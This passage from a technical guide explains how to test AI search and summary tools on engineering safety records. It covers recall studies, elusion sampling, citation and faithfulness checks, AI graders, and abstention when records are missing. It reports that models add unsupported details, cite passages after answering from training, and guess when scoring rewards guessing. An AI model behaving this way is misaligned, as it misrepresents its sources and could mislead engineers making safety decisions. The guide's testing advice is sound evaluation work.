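The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The searchers used STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents by the words in them. The two main defense lawyers wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches. Each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. To be satisfied, the lawyer had to believe that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

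Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain some, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Across the 40 requests they measured, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Recall on individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The true average recall was probably lower, because the researchers looked for missed documents in only part of the collection.

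The paralegals who ran the searches were careful and knew the material. They had spent a year choosing these documents from a larger set, and IBM brought potential customers to watch them search. The lawyers repeated five of the searches themselves and averaged 15% recall, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance.

The main problem was that documents referred to the same thing in different ways. People angry about the accident called it an accident, while those who might be blamed called it an "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here." One piece of equipment appeared as "trap correction", "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these terms and stopped only because they ran out of time.

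The size of the collection made this worse. A single common word could bring up 10,000 documents, so the searchers added more words until the list was short enough to read. Each added word also removed relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. A query that requires five such words will find less than 3% of the relevant documents. Filters for date and document type in a modern tool can also remove relevant documents.

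Current search tools should do much better than STAIRS on some of these problems. An embedding model, which compares passages by meaning, will usually place "incident" close to "accident". But it has no basis for connecting "air truck" with "trap correction", because only the people on that project used the names that way. Old infrastructure archives are full of such local names. The 20% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a modern tool, but the lawyers believed they had found 75%, which is a good reason not to judge recall by asking users.

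### Comparing the tool with people

Gerard Salton, a leading researcher in document retrieval, argued that the STAIRS results were typical of working systems and even rather good. If he was right, an operator needs to know both what share of the relevant records a new tool misses and how that compares with the staff who do the searches now.

Even an expert who reads every document won't score 100%, because experts disagree about what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, consider 65% recall with 65% precision a good result under research conditions, roughly what one expert would score when measured against a second expert's independent judgments. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. Engineering questions are often more precise than legal ones. Two engineers should rarely disagree about whether a report describes a repair to segment 12, so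 an operator can expect higher scores from both staff and tools.

Comparisons between people and AI can be misleading when human reviewers filter only one side's results. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) re-examined a case study in which a generative AI tool reached 87.7% recall, against 64.4% for an established process that combined older machine learning with human review. Reviewers made the final decision on the documents selected by the older software, but nobody reviewed the AI tool's selections in this way. The AI tool also had lower precision, 28.6% against 39.2%, so a larger share of what it returned was irrelevant. The difference almost disappeared when the study measured both processes the same way, either after human review or by counting everything the software selected.

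In a fair trial, the tool and experienced staff search the same collection to answer the same questions, and the same judges assess their results. The trial also records how many documents each returns, because a tool that lists 200 records per question has an advantage over a clerk who lists 20.

The trial should measure recall, the share of relevant records found, at the end of the whole process, because each stage can lose relevant records that the previous stage kept. In Grossman and Cormack's example, a keyword filter finds 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers keep 75% of what remains. The whole process therefore finds 42% of the relevant documents, although the software's supplier could truthfully advertise 80% recall.

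### Testing with records known to exist

The cheapest recall test uses records that staff already know about:

1. People who don't run the tool choose about 100 target records from paper files, crews' notebooks and old incident reports.
2. They include difficult ones, such as faint scans, handwritten notes, records that use an old equipment number, and records for connected equipment.
3. For each target, someone who hasn't read the record writes a question that a worker might ask when the record would matter. This keeps the record's own wording out of the question.
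4. A tester runs each question and notes whether the target appears in the results that the user sees. If the tool writes an answer, the tester also checks whether the language model received the relevant passage.
5. The tester traces each miss to its cause, such as a filter, a bad scan or a low ranking.

A test based on Piper Alpha would use the question "Is pump A ready to start?" and check whether the search finds the suspended permit for the valve. Including the valve's number in the question would make the test too easy.

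If the tool finds all 100 targets, the 3/n rule from the previous section gives an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate for similar records. The miss rate across all records may be higher, because staff know about the targets from earlier searches, so they are probably easier to find than average. Drawing half of the targets at random from the scanning inventory reduces this bias. Keeping some targets secret from the supplier also helps, because the supplier could otherwise tune the tool to find them.

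Operators can also plant invented records, such as a fake leak report for segment 12. They should do this only in a separate copy of the collection, because somebody might act on a fake report in the real one.

### Testing with real questions

A tool that can find one chosen repair report may still miss four others on the same pipe. To measure the share of relevant records it finds, an operator needs real questions, perhaps 50 from work orders and search logs, and a complete list of the records relevant to each.

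Making those lists is expensive. Blair and Maron's experiment took six months, involved two researchers and six support staff, and cost nearly half a million dollars. An operator can save money by choosing some questions about assets whose files are small enough for staff to read in full.

For larger files, the usual shortcut is to run several different searches and judge the relevance of every record that any of them finds. This makes recall look too high, because a record that every search missed never gets onto the list of relevant records. Blair criticized a study of *Harvard Business Review* articles for scoring four search methods against only the documents those methods had found, with no attempt to find what all four had missed. Adding records that staff find by reading files or asking maintenance crews makes the list more complete.

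The people who judge relevance shouldn't know which records the tool returned. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answers. An engineer who knows that the tool passed over a record may agree too readily that it doesn't matter. The test organizer should also show the judges some records twice to see how consistent they are. Blair and Maron did this, and their lawyers were almost perfectly consistent.

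The results should show recall for each question as well as the average. An average of 90% over 50 questions could mean that the tool found about 90% of the relevant records for every question, or that it found all of them for 45 questions and none for the other five. If those five all concern valves that were renumbered in 1985, the operator has found a specific fault to fix.

### The elusion test

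Staff can't list every relevant record in a very large collection, but they can sample the records that a search did not return, which is called an elusion test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

Suppose an operator wants every weld repair report in a collection of 200,000 records. The search returns 1,500 records, and staff confirm that all are relevant. They then draw 3,000 records at random from the other 198,500 and mix in some of the returned records, so the judges can't tell which are which. The judges find no weld repair reports among the 3,000.

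By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of the remaining records could still be relevant:

Records possibly missed = 198,500 × 3 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 200

Recall is at least 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 200) ≈ 88%

True recall may well be higher, but this sample is too small to show it. If the judges had found one relevant record among the 3,000, the upper bound on missed records would have risen to about 310 and the guaranteed recall would have fallen to about 83%. Showing that recall exceeds 99% would require a sample of about 39,000 records with no relevant ones among them, which would take 650 hours to read at a minute per record.

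Legal teams often use a sample of 2,399, which estimates elusion to within two percentage points. Two percent of 198,500 records is nearly 4,000. Grossman and Cormack warn that the margin of error for recall is several times larger than such figures imply. In their view, a sample of this size can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee that the search succeeded.

The test says even less about questions with only a few relevant records. The table shows what the same clean sample of 3,000 would establish for smaller sets of results:

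| Relevant records found | Records that could still be missing | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | About 200 | 88% |
| 200 | About 200 | 50% |
| 20 | About 200 | 9% |
| 3 | About 200 | 1.5% |

The last row covers an engineer who asks for the repair reports on segment 12 and gets three of the five. The sample has only about a 3% chance of containing either missing report, so it will almost certainly come back clean, and a clean result is almost no evidence that the search found every report.

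As a control in their experiment, Blair and Maron sampled at random from the whole collection of 40,000 documents. The sample contained none of the relevant documents the lawyers had missed, even though the lawyers had missed about four-fifths of the relevant documents. Most requests had only 100 to 200 relevant documents in the collection.

They found the missing documents by sampling where such documents were likely to be. If a query required four terms, they looked at documents that contained only three of them, then only two. With an AI tool, staff can sample the records that ranked just below the cut-off, those that a filter removed, and those that mention the same asset. Finding no relevant records there doesn't rule out missing records elsewhere, but this kind of sample is much more likely to expose a bad search.

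### When a decision depends on one record

The safety of a job sometimes depends on one document, such as the only drawing that shows a live gas line. If the search misses that drawing, an elusion sample of 3,000 of the 198,500 records the search didn't return has only a 1.5% chance of including it. An average recall of 99% gives little assurance either, because the drawing could be in the 1% that was missed. Staff need methods that cover every record about a single asset.

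One such method is an exact search for the asset's identifiers. Staff take the current number from the asset register and add its old numbers, serial number, drawing numbers and location. They do the same for everything connected to the asset. The search should return every match rather than stopping at ten. This works better than searching by topic because, as Bauman writes, "Names are easy, concepts are hard." The method fails when OCR has misread a tag or when the author wrote "the north valve" without a number.

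Reading the asset's whole file can find those records. Blair regretted that the BART lawyers had merged the documents for 13 issues into one collection. Separate collections would have averaged about 3,000 documents each, and a searcher could have used much broader queries without getting an unreadable list. A pump's file might contain 400 documents, which would take about 13 hours to read at two minutes each. That is too slow for everyday questions, but reasonable when a crew plans to cut into a line because nobody has found a record of gas in it. A language model can read all 400 first and mark those likely to be relevant, which avoids the ranking cut-off. It can still overlook a relevant page, so it needs a recall test of its own.

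Staff can also run several searches that work in different ways, such as by keyword, by meaning, by date and location, and through the drawing register. The overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of what they all missed. One version, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is:

Records still missing ≈ (number found by exactly one search)² ÷ (2 × number found by exactly two searches)

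Suppose that four searches find 60 different records, with 12 found by only one search and 18 by exactly two. The estimated number of missing records is 12² ÷ (2 × 18), or four. If 30 had been found by only one search and nine by exactly two, the estimate would be 50, and staff should keep looking.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) found that such estimates worked well in simulations for deciding when reviewers could stop. The estimate is too low if the searches share a weakness. For example, four searches of the same OCR text will all miss a page that the OCR couldn't read, even if their results match perfectly. At least one search should therefore use another source, such as the box list or the memory of the person who maintains the pump.

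### What the nuclear studies measured

Published tests of AI search in nuclear power mostly measure whether a tool finds enough to answer a question, which is easier than finding every relevant record.

In the Ontario Power Generation pilot, Mercier and colleagues also measured how high the first relevant result appeared in the list. The average score rose from 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 would mean that a relevant result always came first. None of the gains they tested, including the gain in precision, was statistically significant.

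The pilot scored only the top five results, so it couldn't have shown high recall on a question with many relevant records. If 12 records are relevant, the top five can include at most 42% of them, even when all five results are relevant.

In Ontario, adding plain descriptions to database fields, expanding abbreviations and matching engineers' terms to the suppliers' terms improved answers more than anything else. By contrast, the thesaurus that an engineer spent 18 months building for STAIRS didn't produce a single extra relevant document. It linked engineering terms to one another, but the lawyers needed links between legal issues and the words in the documents. A list of synonyms should therefore start from the questions users ask. The remaining failures in Ontario included ambiguous terms, outdated procedures, vague questions and nearly identical screen codes, all of which belong in a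 set of test questions.

Ontario's other system, which searches regulatory filings, lets the language model decide when to stop. In the process de Costa and colleagues describe, each search returns about five passages and the model judges whether they are enough. If they aren't, it reads a full document only when the expected benefit outweighs the added time and cost. The runs took between 25 seconds and almost four minutes. The authors didn't report recall, so readers can't tell whether the answers left out relevant filings.

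A larger test used the safety analysis report for a reactor designed by NuScale, a US company. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* describes 200 questions about two chapters totaling 512 pages. Each question required finding a fact, making a comparison or judging whether the design met a requirement. The researchers arranged the text as a tree of chapters, sections and paragraphs. Their AI agent could browse the tree, read a section or search by keyword, for up to four rounds. It chose each step based on all the evidence it had collected.

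The agent answered 81.5% of the questions correctly. PageIndex, a method that used the same tree and tools but chose each step using only the question and the latest results, got 43.5%. This is strong evidence that keeping track of earlier findings helps when an answer depends on several sections. The agent's advantage over other methods was smaller. RAPTOR, which prepares layers of summaries in advance and searches once, got 75.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. RAPTOR did slightly better on questions that needed only text, and took about two seconds per question, compared with 48 for the agent. The agent was clearly better on tables, scoring 86% to RAPTOR's 68%.

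The study also measured "context recall" separately from the faithfulness of the answers. Context recall is the share of the expected answer that the retrieved passages supported, and the agent scored 0.92. On questions that needed only one piece of evidence, showing the agent the table of contents before it searched raised this score from 0.45 to 0.89. Operators could do the same with little effort by giving a tool the index of an asset's file. But context recall counts only the evidence needed for the expected answer, so if the person who wrote that answer overlooked a relevant section, the tool's score doesn't drop when it misses that section too.

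The accuracy figures have other limits. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and three AI models graded the answers by majority vote. The correct answer to 98% of the judgment questions was "yes", because the report describes a design that is meant to comply. A program that always answered "yes" might have beaten the agent's 92% on those questions. The agent scored 73% on factual questions, which are closer to asking for a valve's pressure rating.

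The collection was also tiny, at 512 pages. Blair and Maron pointed out that earlier tests of text search, which had more optimistic results, used fewer than a thousand documents, and they argued that recall falls as a collection grows. A plant with millions of pages will have many more near-identical forms competing for the same few places in the results. The plant needs to run its own test on its full collection, because a tool that scores well on 512 pages could score poorly on millions.

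Both the NuScale agent and Ontario's filings system can stop once the model judges that it has enough evidence, much as the BART lawyers stopped when they felt satisfied. That makes sense for "What was the last test pressure?" but is risky for "List every repair to segment 12", because an answer with three repairs can seem complete when there were five. For a request that needs every record, the tool should work through a fixed list, such as every document filed under segment 12 or its old numbers, and stop only at the end.

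## Testing whether answers and summaries match their sources

Even if the search finds all five repair records for segment 12, the language model can misstate a date, drop a condition or leave out the most important repair. Testers can find errors by checking each claim against its source, and omissions by comparing the output with the list of required facts from level 2.

Neither check catches an error in the source record itself, such as PG&E's "seamless" entry.

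### Checking one claim at a time

The tester starts with a saved copy of the question, the answer and the passages that the model received, and then:

1. Splits the answer into single claims. "Crews tested segment 12 with water at 720 psi in 1991" makes three claims, about the water, the pressure and the year. Each claim should repeat the name of the asset.
2. Opens the cited passage for each claim and reads far enough around it to see the heading, the units and any exceptions.
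3. Marks the claim as supported, contradicted or absent. A passage supports a claim only if it backs every part of it.
4. Looks for each absent claim in the rest of the document. If the fact is on another page, the claim may be true but the citation is wrong.
5. Compares the whole answer with the list of required facts.

Contradicted and absent claims usually have different causes. A contradicted claim suggests the model misread the passage, perhaps by taking a figure from the wrong row. A claim absent from the source may come from another document or the model's training data, or the model may have made it up. It may be true, but an engineer can't rely on it until somebody finds a source.

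Marking whole sentences is quicker but doesn't show which part is wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 systems this way at TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. A sentence earned one point if its citation fully supported it, half a point if the citation partly supported it, and nothing otherwise. This is good enough for ranking systems, but "Crews tested segment 12 in 1991 at 780 psi" would earn half a point if the year were right and the pressure wrong, even though the wrong pressure could endanger people.

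### A summary that scores 90% and is unusable

Suppose a tool summarizes an inspection report on a road bridge. Before seeing the summary, an engineer reads the report and lists 12 findings that the summary has to include.

The summary makes 10 claims, and the report supports nine of them. The tenth is that the cracks in one girder have not grown since 2022. The report contains no such finding, because the inspector couldn't reach the girder this year. Each supported claim covers one required finding. The summary omits the other three: a blocked drain, the next inspection date and a 15-ton load limit.

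Faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%

Coverage = required findings reported ÷ all required findings = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

A planner who relied on this summary, which omits the load limit, could send a 30-ton crane onto the bridge. Both percentage scores would be the same if the summary had instead left out a note about peeling paint, so the engineer needs to mark some findings as essential. A summary fails if it omits or contradicts any of them, whatever its scores.

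For inspection reports, essential findings include restrictions, immediate hazards, deadlines, temporary repairs and anything the inspector could not examine. Without that last item, a partial inspection looks like a full one, as it did at Carmont.

Google's researchers use a similar list to test answers to questions about images. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had people list the essential facts for each question, then scored coverage and contradictions separately. OpenAI's GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, but did both in only 44.1%. A supplier that reports only one of these measures can therefore make a tool look much better than it is. The coverage figures are also generous by engineering standards, because a bridge summary needs every essential fact and the automatic grader passes answers that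 include most of them.

The coverage check also catches vague answers. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the source, but it doesn't answer the question of why revenue fell. Cheng and colleagues count such answers as failures in their test of answers from documents. An operator should also count "Inspectors noted some defects on the bridge" as a failure, because it doesn't identify the defects.

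### Typical faults

Most faults are small changes to something that the record really does say:

| Fault | Source record | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | "Replaced valve seal" | Crews replaced the valve seal after a leak |
| Rounded number | Wall 4.8 mm thick, minimum 5.0 mm | The wall is about 5 mm thick |
| Changed unit | Tighten bolts to 90 lb-ft | Tighten bolts to 90 N·m |
| Dropped condition | May stay in service if inspected every six months | May stay in service |
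| Dropped hedge | No cracks seen on the surfaces within reach | No cracks |
| Merged assets | Overhaul of pump P-101A in 2019; leak at pump P-101B | Pump P-101 is leaking despite its 2019 overhaul |

Rounding the wall thickness hides that the pipe is thinner than its minimum. Changing the unit leaves the bolts about a quarter looser than they should be.

Added detail seems to be by far the most common of these faults, at least in medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back every claim with an exact quote. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims that went beyond their quotes, and 347 of those added a detail. For example, it wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the starting time wasn't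 in the quote. Another 40 claims overstated the strength of the advice, for instance by changing "should" to "must". Nine applied the advice to too many patients, and five presented a statistical link as a cause.

These counts don't show which faults are most dangerous. An added detail may well be true and appear elsewhere in the document, but dropping "if inspected every six months" turns a temporary permission into a permanent one. The tester should therefore record the type of fault as well as the score.

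Software can list every number and unit in the answer and look for each one in the cited passage. This takes almost no time and catches most changed digits. It will also flag correct unit conversions, which a person can quickly approve. It won't catch a number that appears in the passage but is attached to the wrong pump in the answer. The best protection against merging details from different assets is to write the full equipment tag into every claim, as in "P-101A is leaking" rather than "the pump is leaking", so that the claim is easy to check.

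### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation can be real, exact and relevant without proving the sentence before it. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each claim had a citation, whether the quote appeared word for word in the cited section, and whether the quote supported the whole claim. They used an AI grader for the third check.

Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Almost all the rest had partial support, so a tester who accepts any related quote would score the model at about 98% instead of 37%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

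Zhang and colleagues had an AI model search the sections that Opus 5 had read for evidence missing from its quotes. This raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the main fault was quoting too little, not inventing facts. That is somewhat reassuring, but an engineer who sees only the quote still has to open the document to check the claim, which the quote was supposed to make unnecessary.

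Short sentences had better support than long ones, so an easy improvement is for an operator to instruct the tool to put one fact in each sentence. Most models also did better when the researchers told them that the quotes had to support every point, though a gap remained. All the questions had answers in the guidelines, so a tool that searches old, incomplete records could do worse.

A tool's citation score also depends on whether the supplier counts sentences that have no citation. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer in which one sentence is fully supported by its citation, one is partially supported and one has no citation. The score is 0.75 if averaged over the two citations, but 0.5 if averaged over all three sentences. An operator should ask for the average over all sentences, because a tool can raise its average over citations by leaving its weakest claims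 uncited.

### Citations added after the answer was formed

A model may also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that looks suitable. This is more likely for public codes, common equipment and standard limits than for the test pressure of one particular pipe, which probably wasn't in its training data. If a plant's license sets a stricter limit than the general standard, the model may give the standard's limit but cite the license.

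There is evidence that models don't always use the text they retrieve. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined small models trained with rewards only for correct final answers. On questions that needed several searches, the best of the models they highlighted properly used the retrieved text in about 59% of its reasoning steps, as judged by another AI model. A model that they also rewarded for using the evidence did so more often and gave more correct answers.

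*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested how accurately a model answers when a document conflicts with its training. The researchers replaced key names in the passages with other names of the same kind, so the document's answer was no longer the familiar one. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 71% to 56%. Adding irrelevant passages on similar topics also reduced accuracy, to 59%.

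Operators can test whether a tool's answers come from the passages it cites by altering those passages. In a separate test copy of the collection, staff change a limit in each of 30 documents to an unusual but plausible value and ask the tool for it. If they change 120 °C to 135 °C and the tool still answers 120 °C, the figure didn't come from the cited passage. Staff can also delete the passage and repeat the question. An unchanged answer is a warning sign, unless another document in the collection gives the same value.

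### Letting the model quote only what is there

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to prevent invented quotes. The researchers, from the University of Toulouse and the Airbus subsidiary Airbus Protect, had in mind aircraft maintenance, where crews must follow approved manuals exactly.

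A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The new method changes the scores inside quotes:

1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts a quote.
2. The software finds every token that could come next if the quote is to match a continuous stretch of text in the retrieved passages.
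3. It keeps the scores of those tokens and of the closing bracket, and sets all other scores to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
4. When the model produces the closing bracket, it can write freely again.

For a token v, the rule is:

New score(v) = old score(v) if v continues an exact quote or closes the bracket; otherwise −∞

Suppose the tool has retrieved both test forms for segment 12, and the model has written "[Test pressure". The forms continue with "680 psi" and "720 psi", so the model can't write 780 in the quote, but it can still choose 680, the outdated figure from 1968. The method guarantees that the quoted words are in a retrieved passage, but not that the passage is the right one, that it is current, or that the OCR software read it correctly.

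With three small open models, between 98.1% and 100% of the quotes were exact. The few failures apparently occurred when a model joined the opening bracket to the next letter in a single token, so the software didn't recognize the start of a quote.

Signé and colleagues say that under existing methods, the share of quotes that were exact fell below 40% in technical domains. That figure comes from one earlier method, SEMQA, which asks the model to put its own quotes in brackets. With Mistral-Nemo, only 37.1% of those quotes were exact on a set of medical questions, but on the aerospace questions 75% to 96% were exact, depending on the model and the number of passages.

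The researchers took the 1,420 aerospace questions from SQuAD 2.0, a general reading-comprehension dataset, rather than from maintenance manuals. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 write a sentence containing each answer. One question asks when the Space Race began. Performance on torque tables and step-by-step procedures is therefore still unknown.

The aerospace results also show that an exact quote does not guarantee a correct answer. When the tool used the model Qwen3 and received only the right passage, every quote was exact, but the quotes matched the expected answer exactly only 40% of the time. This measure is strict, since a quote that is one word too long fails. On a looser measure, which checks whether any of the quoted text contained the right answer, the score was 88.5%.

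An exact quote can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For example, the model could quote "operate above 576 psi" from "Do not operate above 576 psi". The tool should therefore display the whole sentence around each quote, and preferably an image of the page.

On medical questions with long passages, the method took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for SEMQA. This delay hardly matters for maintenance work. The software also has to change the model's token scores, which is a bigger obstacle. An operator can do this with a model on its own computers, but many commercial AI services don't allow it.

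Restricting quotes in advance is less necessary for the strongest commercial models. Zhang and colleagues simply asked for exact quotes, and all the quotes from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed their check, which allowed minor differences in formatting. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 69.0% passed. Ordinary software can compare each finished quote with the source and reject any that don't match. Restricting quotes in advance is most useful for small models that run on site, which some nuclear plants need for security.

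### How an answer can be faithful and wrong

*LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* reports a faithfulness score of 0.93 and an accuracy of 81.5% as headline results for an AI agent tested on NuScale's reactor documents, but the two figures come from different versions of the agent. The version that labeled how the retrieved passages related to one another had a faithfulness score of 0.93 but answered only 81.0% of the questions correctly. Without that step, accuracy was 81.5% and faithfulness was about 0.90.

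The gap exists in both versions because faithfulness compares each claim with the retrieved passages, while accuracy compares the whole answer with the one the question's author expected. If a tool takes segment 12's latest test pressure from the 1968 form, its answer of 680 psi is faithful to that form but incorrect.

In the version with the labeling step, 38 answers were marked wrong, and 29 of those scored well on both faithfulness and the relevance of the retrieved evidence. The researchers blame most of the 29 on strict grading. In one case, the expected answer was 578 cubic feet, the volume of the pressurizer, a vessel that controls the reactor's pressure. The agent gave that figure, also gave the volume of the vessel's cylindrical section, and was marked wrong.

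The researchers' failure rate of 4.5%, or nine of the 200 answers, assumes that all 29 answers in the "expression / reasoning" group are harmless. But they say only that differences in wording were the main pattern in this group. An answer would also belong there if the agent found the right pages but drew the wrong conclusion. A nuclear engineer would have to read the 29 answers before anyone relied on the 4.5% rate.

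Of the 200 answers, 38 were wrong and another 38 were correct but not fully supported by the retrieved evidence, which leaves roughly 120 that were both correct and well supported. This is the most useful figure for a safety review, and readers cannot get it from either 0.93 or 81.5%. Operators should count the answers that pass both tests instead of reporting two separate averages.

### What the latest benchmarks measured

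Published rates of unsupported statements range from under 1% to more than 60%, mostly because the tests count different things.

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published new results for answers based on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 50 pages. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. The share of individual claims that are supported can be much higher than these scores. If an answer contains 10 claims and each has a 97% chance of being supported, the whole answer passes only 74% of the time, assuming that errors are independent.

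Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. A supplier's upgrade can therefore make a records tool less faithful to its sources, even if the new model is better at other tasks.

In February 2026, *Hunt Instead of Wait* reported much lower rates for models that analyze databases. On average, 4.1% of the findings from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.6% of those from Gemini 3 Flash had no basis in the data. But the test counted only true findings that the model apparently knew from training. It left out false findings, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a reader would be misled.

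Document length also affects faithfulness. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) found that the best of the open models it tested made up 1.2% of its answers when given 32,000 tokens of documents, while the median model made up about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, every model made up at least 10%. An operator that retrieves more pages to improve recall should therefore measure faithfulness again.

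In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that between 13% and 78% of claims were fully supported. Their test is the strictest of the group because the quote alone has to prove the claim. It is also the closest to what an engineer needs when checking a figure in a hurry. None of these rates predicts how often claims will be supported in an archive of scanned test forms, so an operator needs to check a few hundred claims from its own tool.

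### How well AI graders agree with people

Checking 200 answers by hand takes about 67 hours if each answer has 10 claims and each claim takes two minutes. Most published studies therefore use a second language model as the grader, and many suppliers do the same.

The evidence on AI graders is mixed. At TREC in 2024, human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed 56% of the time on whether a source gave a sentence full, partial or no support. GPT-4o was more lenient, marking 1,211 of 6,742 sentences as having no support, while the human judges marked 2,338. But another person who reviewed 537 of the cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. Some of the disagreement was therefore human error, so an operator shouldn't treat one engineer's marks as the truth.

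When the judges could see GPT-4o's mark before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%. Thakur and colleagues used different topics for this part, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, testers should mark each claim before they see the AI's mark, as the judges in a search test do.

More recent graders have done better on some tasks. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from long AI-written reports and agreed with the AI grader on 69% of them. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that AI graders and people agreed on 80% to 95% of claims, depending on the grader and the person. In that study, the AI was sometimes stricter, and GPT-5.2 rejected as overstated 12 claims that one of the human checkers had accepted. For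 safety-critical records, the stricter reading is usually better.

Zhang and colleagues report the best agreement. They use Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On 70 claims, the AI grader scored 0.86 with one person and 0.81 with another, close to the 0.85 between the two people. Both people co-wrote the study, so they knew exactly what the categories meant. The choice of grader also mattered, because two other AI models scored only 0.79 and 0.65 against the first.

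That grader's task was easy because it received one claim and its quotes at a time. The graders in Google's document test have to judge an entire answer against an entire document. Cheng and colleagues compared these graders with human ratings of 320 answers, and the counts here are calculated from their published rates. People found unsupported claims in 68 of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of these and wrongly rejected 42 good answers, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. Overall, the two graders agreed with people on 76% and 72% of the answers, below the 79% that a grader would have scored by approving every answer.

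It therefore makes sense to give an AI grader one claim and one passage at a time, and it may also help to give it examples that people have already marked. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara, a company that has ranked models by their rate of unsupported statements since 2023, built a grader of this kind because existing detectors had weaknesses. Testing graders on long documents remains difficult. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found a severe shortage of suitable test sets, partly because long documents take people so long to mark.

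Even a weak grader can produce an average score close to the true one. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. The grader catches only 25 of these and wrongly rejects 38 supported claims. It rejects 63 in total, so it reports a faithfulness of 93.7%, close to the true figure of 95%, even though it has approved half of the unsupported claims. Such a grader is useful for comparing two versions of a tool, but it isn't reliable enough to approve an individual answer that a crew is about to act on.

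Before using a grader, an operator should find out how many bad claims it approves. Two engineers can separately mark 200 real claims and settle their disagreements. They then add 100 claims with deliberate faults, such as a changed unit, a missing condition or the tag of a neighboring pump, and run the grader on all 300. If it approves 10 of the 20 claims with a missing condition, a person has to check conditions, even if the grader does well on numbers.

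## What to do when records are missing, in conflict or doubtful

Checking answers against their sources can't help when the source itself is wrong or missing. If the file for segment 12 lists the wrong grade of steel, a tool that reports the file accurately will repeat the error. If the file lists no grade, the tool may supply one from a similar pipe or from its training data. Either way, the engineer sees a plausible value with no warning that it is doubtful.

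The operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the records can't settle a question. There are four useful responses, and a difficult case may need all of them:

1. The tool abstains, which means replying that the records do not answer the question instead of guessing. It lists the collections and equipment numbers it searched, so the engineer can see what it left out.
2. If records disagree, the tool shows each value with its document, date and revision, and doesn't choose between them.
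3. If somebody has to make a decision before the question is settled, an engineer uses a conservative value from a regulation or company standard.
4. Staff test or inspect the asset and file the result as a new source record.

The conservative value shouldn't come from the language model. If asked for "a safe assumption" about the steel, the model would produce another guess, and the word "safe" would make that guess more persuasive.

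### How often models guess

Many tests give a model one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing can raise its score but never lower it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics that subtracts points for wrong answers and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. The testing firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions on which a model guesses, among those it doesn't answer correctly.

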